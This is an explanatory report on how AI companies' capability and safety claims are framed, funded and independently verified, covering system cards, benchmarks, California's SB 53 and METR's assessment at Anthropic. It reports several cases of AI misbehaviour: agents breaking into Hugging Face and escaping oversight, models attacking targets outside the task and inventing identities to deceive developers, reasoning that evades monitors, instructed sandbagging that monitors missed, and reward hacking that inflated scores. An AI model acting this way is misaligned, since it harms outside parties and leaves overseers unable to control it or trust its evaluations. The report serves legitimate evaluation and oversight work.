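Scale AI and Mercor rank the models of companies that buy, or might buy, their training data. High scores might please these customers, but low scores could help sell them data to improve their models. Early scores were very low on both Mercor's APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI helped create. We wouldn't expect this if the companies were trying to please customers, but the scores are equally consistent with honest testing and with an attempt to sell data.

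Nonprofits also have financial ties to the AI industry. Epoch AI lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not how much they paid. It also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. Most of its listed donations come from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose grants total about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A LessWrong commenter used job advertisements to estimate that Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, far more than Epoch AI delivered.

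Paying for an evaluation hasn't always produced a good score. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch AI published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Network errors on eight of the 48 problems contributed to that result, and Epoch AI could have cited them to delay publication if it had wanted to please xAI.

Publicity can be as valuable as money to a small organisation. OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to its December 2024 launch event, where the foundation announced that an early o3 had scored 76%, or 88% with no limit on computing power (ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*). Such invitations could make a benchmark maker reluctant to publish unfavourable results. But on the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published the lower scores from its standard harness alongside those OpenAI preferred.

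### The case for company money

Good tests are expensive because they take a lot of expert work. More than 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified needed at least 828 separate reviews by experienced engineers. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath might have stayed a pilot.

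Companies also know things about their models that outsiders don't. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The model's private reasoning, which an outside tester would not have seen, showed that it remembered release notes for the software it was supposed to fix.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft argue that OpenAI's deal to fund FrontierMath undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They are right about the secrecy and the verbal promise. But the held-out results don't show that OpenAI benefited, and a competitor has led the benchmark, so the damage to trust in FrontierMath is clearer than any distortion of its scores.

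The stronger objection to company money is that it influences which tests get made. A laboratory will more readily pay for a hard mathematics test, where a high score is good publicity, than for a test of how often its products mislead customers. Honest scores on existing tests can't correct for that.

### Safeguards for each kind of influence

Disclosure addresses secret funding, but to be useful it has to come before contributors start work and cover the terms of the contract as well as the sponsor's name. Epoch AI now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Disclosure lets people decide whether to contribute and how much to trust a result, but it doesn't remove the sponsor's advantages.

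Held-out questions limit what a company gains from access to a benchmark, if there are enough of them. Even if Epoch AI had held out half of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, a comparison of a model's scores on the two halves would have had a margin of error of about 11 points. Held-out sets are therefore good at detecting memorised answers but often miss a small advantage from repeated testing during development.

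Having an independent body keep the questions and run the tests would also deal with repeated testing. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, testing it means sending the questions there. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, by running it through another company, Fireworks. It can't do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, so it has to rely on those companies' promises about what they do with the data.

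None of these measures addresses sponsors' influence over benchmark design. To limit that influence, outsiders need to choose the tasks or at least see how the sponsor chose them. FrontierMath Erdős does fairly well because Bloom, an independent mathematician, picked the problems and Epoch AI published the code, though the selection is openly a matter of taste.

When a company declares a test finished, it should publish the faulty items so that others can rescore their models without them. It should also report scores on both the old benchmark and its replacement for at least one more release. The decision would be more credible if it came from an organisation with no model in the ranking. Epoch AI's "Flawed" label on SWE-bench Verified is a good alternative to removal, because it warns readers and still lets them see the scores.

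## How system cards frame capability

Even when a benchmark is sound, the company that publishes the score chooses how to frame it through comparisons, order, wording and emphasis. It can truthfully present a score of 64% as a new record or as failure on more than a third of the questions. Release posts and system cards often frame the same model differently.

### What a system card contains

System cards grew out of model cards, short descriptions of a model's uses and limits that researchers at Google proposed in 2019. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only 75.2% had any fields about safety. The amount of safety information depended on which company wrote the card, not on how many people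 used the model.

The leading companies write much longer documents. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers harmful requests, medical answers, factual errors, alignment (how well the model does what people intend) and dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It also summarises the findings of outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. A shorter safety overview from OpenAI repeats points from the start of the card.

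The release post is written for customers and compares Astra with rival models. The system card, written for safety specialists and regulators, mostly compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models and explains the weaknesses of many tests beside their results.

The system card also has more legal weight than the release post. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and they can do this in a system card. The EU's AI Act has its own disclosure rules, which apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The California law applies mainly to those trained with more than 10^26 (Chae et al.). No law requires a company to write a release post, but a misleading one can still break advertising rules.

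### One model in two documents

The table compares Astra's release post, as it stood two days after the launch, with the card as corrected later in September.

| Topic | Release post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacks on a planted target outside the task | Astra 0%, Sol 48% | Astra 0%, Sol 55.4%, with a warning about how little a zero proves |
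| Monitoring the model's reasoning | Harder, in tests that asked Astra to evade monitoring | Harder, in those tests and in others without such a request |
| ExploitBench | 100%, with a concern about contamination later in the post | 100%, which "may be artificially inflated" |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 64.7% |

OpenAI's system card makes a much narrower claim than "most aligned" in the world, and supports it with a long series of tests against Sol. The broader claim has less support, since only one of the six alignment rows in the post includes other companies' models.

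Near the top of the post, OpenAI cites a test it designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The researchers took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking test, and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone however often it fails at the assigned problem. Sol attacked it in about half of its attempts, and Astra never did. In the card, OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary, because the test involved only two planted services during unusually difficult challenges.

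The card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, while the post gives 48%, which may come from another setting. The post's figure makes Astra's improvement look slightly smaller, so the difference doesn't favor OpenAI's new model.

In a related test, AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts (12%), in some cases inventing identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and AISI couldn't tell how much this explained its behaviour. The card has no rates for other models on this test, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that Astra is better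 aligned than they are. However, OpenAI's post includes the 0% result but not the 12% one.

The post is least complete on monitoring, in which OpenAI uses other models to check Astra's private reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In the post, OpenAI bases its finding that Astra is harder to monitor on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. In the card, OpenAI also reports a decline in tests with no such request, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The shorter reasoning affects all users, most of whom will never ask a model to hide its reasoning. The card's opening summary is also incomplete, though less so, because OpenAI describes the findings there as "largely based on adversarial evaluations".

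The adversarial tests also matter for capability claims, because the card's scores could understate a model's abilities if it deliberately failed a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. Astra was following instructions, so these results aren't evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

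The claims about alignment and monitoring don't contradict each other, because a model can behave better and still be harder to check. But harder monitoring does weaken some of the evidence for better behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, so part of the difference could come from Astra writing less down. The planted-target test doesn't have this problem because it checks what the model did.

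Apollo also found that 41.1% of Astra's samples included remarks that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. After three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

For ExploitBench, the card gives an example of the contamination OpenAI suspected. Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw that was already public, and used that one to complete the attack.

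### The change log

OpenAI lists its revisions at the top of the card. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment results. The new text explains which tests OpenAI built after Astra's training and warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

On the same day, OpenAI rewrote a section on what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. It added examples, which probably help, but "to reduce confusion" it also removed a chart that let readers compare models.

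The HealthBench correction came on 22 September. If the 63.4% in the release post was the uncorrected score for HealthBench Professional, the faulty setup had lowered Astra's score by 1.3 points, so the mistake wasn't in OpenAI's favour. The log omits the old values, so readers can't tell from it how large each correction was.

HealthBench also shows how much context a card can add to a score. Longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. The card gives both scores, but OpenAI used only the less flattering adjusted score in the post.

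The log is better practice than OpenAI followed with the release post, where several scores changed in the first two days without one.

### What readers still can't check

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who commented on those changing scores, also told Forlini that the card contained "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. In its statement to Forlini, OpenAI defended its revised scores but didn't address this complaint.

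Whether the 8-point gap between Astra's rate of 4.2% and Sol's 12.2% could be luck depends heavily on the number of test items. With 100 items, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the improvement would only just be distinguishable from luck. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 2.4 points. OpenAI does give the number of questions for many other tests in the card, including all four that it uses for its High threshold in biology.

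*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers got the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the company's interpretation. The interpretation should include what result would have changed the company's conclusion. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, an independent body can confirm it instead.

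STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a poor benchmark.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. It counts 23 criteria, apparently by merging those that are alternatives to each other. At least one report partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

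Individual tests met fewer criteria than the total of 16 suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, while Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 and Google at most 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. On a virology troubleshooting test, Google reported confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

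Omissions in system cards can change what readers conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Google models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggested no progress. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

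Three reports are a small sample, and all three researchers had helped write the standard they applied. The researchers invited the companies' safety teams to challenge their judgements before publishing. Astra's card suggests some improvement since then. OpenAI now uses the harder version of the virology test, reports the scores of 36 human experts and states a threshold for each biology test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy. Its software collects published results, links each one to a description of its benchmark and marks what is missing, so companies don't have to fill in another form. It shows whether anyone could re-run the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether others got a different score. Specialists can see the individual settings, while policymakers get a plain summary, such as a note that nobody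 has documented how the testers prompted the model.

The system covered about 102,000 results in June 2026. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders recorded 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers recorded none. The 96.5% is a harsh measure because a result missing one setting counts the same as one missing all of them. Developers may also have disclosed settings in documents that the project hadn't imported.

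Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of results from several organisations, scores differed by more than 5%, though the method does not account for chance, which would explain some of the differences.

An evaluation card for Astra's hallucination score would put Reuel and Hardy's complaint next to the score, where readers would see it. The card couldn't give the number of items, which only OpenAI knows.

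### Claims of danger

Companies also make capability claims about harm. When a company warns that its model can break into well-protected computers, it also tells customers that the model is very good at finding software flaws. The company may also have to strengthen its safeguards, because companies' safety policies require this once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

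OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under its policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. In a laboratory, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack an operating system and a browser without advice. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to defeat a version of the browser that lacked some normal defences, and another 12 to defeat the official release.

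Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Success against two systems is weak evidence for "many", so OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating despite the uncertainty.

OpenAI encrypted Astra's files, monitored all of its internal work with tools and paused projects that didn't comply. The released version refuses to write demonstration attacks. But in its post, OpenAI also presents Astra's abilities as a benefit to defenders, who can find and patch weaknesses faster, and promises less restrictive access in the following weeks. Accepting these restrictions makes OpenAI's claim about Astra's abilities more credible than a boast would be, but the claim is still good publicity.

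Safety tests can also reverse the usual scoring incentives. Astra refuses many biology questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to estimate the most it might know. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90%, above the experts' 80%. Counting refusals as correct would exaggerate a model's ability in a sales document, but it is a sensible precaution when assessing whether the model is dangerous.

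Without such an adjustment, the results in a system card can fall short of executives' claims. On a test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. The 80th-percentile score among 19 PhD scientists tested by OpenAI was 54%. Astra may still beat the average scientist, but its score fits poorly with Altman's description of the much older GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert "in anything".

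Companies can also have reasons to stay below a threshold. OpenAI found that Astra didn't reach its High level for AI self-improvement, and three days after publishing the card it announced that it had built an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, because an intern needs direction and may fall well short of a dangerous level. But OpenAI had more to gain from applying the label "intern" generously than from applying "High" generously.

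In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, and held it back from general release. Critics objected to how Anthropic presented the danger, because the most quoted success rate came from a simplified browser test without some normal defences. Most of the successes relied on two flaws that the browser's makers had already fixed, and the rate fell steeply when those flaws were excluded. Some critics suspected that Anthropic was building excitement before its stock-market listing.

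Anthropic said that releasing the model widely would have been too risky and that defenders would benefit from tools like it. It had also published the lower result itself, so the dispute is about emphasis, not false numbers. The critics were right that readers need both rates, but their suspicion about motive is harder to support. Withholding a product costs money, and a company can sincerely fear a model while enjoying the publicity.

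In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its policy applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had relied on expected progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Covering expected speed-ups commits the company to act before the danger arrives, as a safety policy should. Through the filing, Anthropic also told potential investors, nine days before trading began, that it expected its research to accelerate. Outsiders can't test an expectation as they can a score, although the evaluator METR thought an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration.

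### California's rule on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also follow their published safety frameworks and, Fortune (2026) reports, may not mislead people about whether they have done so. The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

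The rule also applies outside system cards, so an executive's interview could break it. As worded, it could cover exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. It doesn't cover ordinary boasts such as "the best model for software engineering". "The world's most aligned model" is a harder case, since the state would have to show that the phrase misled people about catastrophic risk.

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following the safety commitments in its own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The accusation was not a lawsuit, and only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53.

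California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

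This allegation is close to what SB 53 forbids, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so it could still invoke SB 53. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and no court had yet decided what counts as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

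## Independent verification of capability claims

Independent verification is a check of a company's claim by someone who neither made the model nor gains from the result. It can happen before anyone buys the product, whereas a court can decide whether a statement misled people, but usually long after they relied on it. How much the check can settle depends mostly on what the checker can see.

| Form of verification | What the checker sees | Claims it can settle | What it leaves open |
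|---|---|---|---|
| Public replication | Published questions and a model on sale | The model gets this score with these settings | Whether the model learned the answers in training |
| Certified scoring | Hidden questions, with the test's owner running the model | The model gets this score on unpublished questions | Whether the test measures the ability in the headline |
| Official grading | The model's answers, with the usual judges marking them | The answers meet the standard for human entrants | How the company produced the answers |
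| Access to internal data | Unreleased scores, company records and staff | Claims about unreleased models or the company's own research | How far readers can check the checker |
| Continuous audit | The same material as it changes | Whether a claim still holds | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Public replication is the cheapest form of independent verification, and it works well for plain scores. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond, for example, would have exposed any large exaggeration. But outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and companies often announce results from experimental ones. A rerun also can't detect contamination, because a model that memorised the answers will give them again.

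### ARC Prize's certified scores

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tries to deal with contamination through its ARC Prize Verified programme. ARC Prize runs each model on puzzles it has never published and recognises only those scores as verified. The model then appears on the official leaderboard with a badge that its maker can display. Companies had been quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches, and startups had quoted them to raise money, although they often used different puzzles and prompts.

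The badge certifies a score obtained under a particular procedure, so readers still need to know the settings, such as which harness was used for each of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The badge also can't show that solving puzzles is a good measure of general intelligence, which companies usually want readers to infer.

Five AI companies donate to ARC-AGI-3, helping to pay for more and better games, technical infrastructure, and work to get researchers to use the benchmark. ARC Prize states that donations don't affect testing or scores, and that every donor company has agreed to its standard testing policy. To back this up, it recruited a panel of academics, Todd Gureckis, Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, to audit its testing. They are to oversee testing on hidden puzzles, check that the method is fair and consistent, and help write public guidance on testing.

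A panel like this could notice if the foundation gave a sponsor's model extra attempts. It would be harder to judge subtler differences, such as testing one company's model at six effort levels and a competitor's at one for lack of time, as happened with Astra and Claude Opus 5. The foundation doesn't list approving or overturning individual scores among the panel's duties. The panel's reports would be the best evidence that the donor rule works, especially if they covered how much time and money the foundation spent on each company's models.

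### Two gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold medals, which required at least 35 of 42 points.

On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 by solving five problems. Three former Olympiad medallists had marked each proof separately, and OpenAI finalized the scores once all three agreed. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini. The Olympiad's own coordinators had marked Gemini's proofs, using the same criteria as for the students.

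Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that OpenAI couldn't claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which weren't public. Luong was a competitor, but his objection was fair because one lost point would have meant silver. Former medallists are well qualified to judge such proofs, though, and OpenAI published its proofs so that any mathematician could look for a gap. The weakness of its process was that the company chose the graders and could have withheld a poor result.

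Official grading didn't remove every doubt about Google DeepMind's result either. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, cautioned that the organisers could confirm whether a proof was correct but couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether people helped. Both companies reported that their models kept to the students' time limits. Google DeepMind also disclosed that it had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

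The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods before the contest. This rule is sensible because a company that commits to a method in advance can't pick its best attempt afterwards. Official grading would be stronger still if companies had to register beforehand and the organisers published every score.

Neither gold-medal system was on sale at the time. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the same six problems to publicly available models. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Both Google results could be accurate because they came from different systems, but a customer who relied on the gold-medal result would have overestimated the model they could buy.

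### Machine-checked proofs

When a computer can check a proof, nobody has to argue about marks. At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system wrote its solutions in Lean, the programming language that Epoch AI now uses for its test on Erdős problems. A Lean proof contains the theorem and every step of the reasoning, written in the language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. Anyone can download the proof and run the check again without having to trust the company, the model or a panel of experts.

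People checking a Lean proof need to read the theorem statement. Some of Lean's rules are easy to overlook. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. A formal statement can therefore be subtly easier to prove than the intended problem, and Lean's kernel will accept a proof of the wrong statement. Checking a one-page statement is still far less work than checking a hundred-page proof.

A Lean proof can verify that a theorem is true, but not that a model proved it without help. The proof doesn't show whether a mathematician suggested the key idea, how many attempts failed or what the work cost. Those details have to come from the company's records.

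A program can't verify claims of expert-level performance because nobody can state them precisely enough. In many professions even the experts disagree about what good work is, as GDPval's graders often did. A claim of expertise is also a claim about how a model will usually perform, so a hundred good legal memos are evidence for it but can't settle it the way one correct proof settles a theorem.

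Some parts of an expert's work can be checked almost conclusively. A program written to break into a test computer either works or doesn't, and a chemist can measure whether a proposed molecule binds to its target. A company could cite results like these as evidence of its model's expertise, but they would not support a claim that the model is an expert in "anything".

### METR's study at Anthropic

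Some claims concern things outsiders can't see, such as how much AI speeds up a company's own research. OpenAI measured this speedup itself when it announced its research intern. Anthropic instead let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine its internal data and publish the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

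Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result. The team was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

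The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. As a hypothetical example of the first explanation, if the index rose by 10 points a year before the change and 19 after it, progress became 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier models were really improving by 13.5 points a year, progress became only 1.4 times as fast.

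METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If both central estimates are right and the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff who write code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. An executive who quoted the poll would badly mislead people about the company's progress, even if the quote were accurate.

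AP (2026) also shortened the finding, summarising it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This leaves out the finding's range of uncertainty and the fact that it applies only to well-specified tasks.

#### What Anthropic had said in August

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the report's own indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

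The public sentence was literally true of a figure such as 1.97, but it was a poor description because estimates this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the line, when its own staff thought the company might have crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

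METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, published in February. It judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. Both reviews found problems that readers could only have suspected from the public reports.

#### What readers can't check

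Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The topics it couldn't discuss included forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the study harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up progress could be dangerous. With the details redacted, however, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR is more credible here because it doesn't sell the models, but a second evaluator with the same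 access would show how much the estimate depends on METR's judgement.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. Being able to cancel part of an inspection gives a company some control over the findings, even if it never edits them.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR's study was a single examination. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also announced programmes that place outside assessors in their offices.

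Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works on more limited terms with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

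In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements also cover conflicts of interest, how to resolve disputes and how long assessors must wait before changing sides.

The work at OpenAI is more narrowly defined than at Anthropic. A six-person Apollo Research team is to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

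Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord on superintelligence, without mentioning what Altman had said in September. Altman's promise of access was itself an executive claim, which outsiders could compare with the contract.

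By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the contract. They know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and it reveals no trade secrets.

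### Proposals for access and assurance

Several proposals would replace these private arrangements with common standards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and matches them to the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

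| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine the internals fully and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

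Time also matters. The researchers note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who have a month instead of a few days can build new tests and investigate odd results, rather than only running the tests they already have. It is useful to separate these aspects because they don't always go together. In its autumn study, METR had extensive information about Anthropic's unreleased models but could not use them.

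Access describes what evaluators may do, and assurance describes how confident readers can be in what they find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
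- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. It is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
- AAL-3 has auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted. Nobody can yet do this reliably.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

The levels would help readers see how little most existing checks can rule out. A visiting team that reads the documents it is given can find mistakes and inconsistencies, but it would probably miss anything the company deliberately hid. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit from demand for it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since few other people have tried to do the work.

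In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to decide, for each test, which of three claims they are testing. A claim that a model can do something when the setup brings out its best calls for the strongest credible harness. A claim that one model beats another calls for the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. A claim that a model's safeguards hold calls for the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount. Under these rules, OpenAI's own comparison of Astra with other models on ARC-AGI-3 needed a label explaining that the harnesses differed.

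The playbook also lists things that distort scores: contamination, refusals, faulty questions, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. Rerunning the test without that review would have reproduced the 13-hour estimate.

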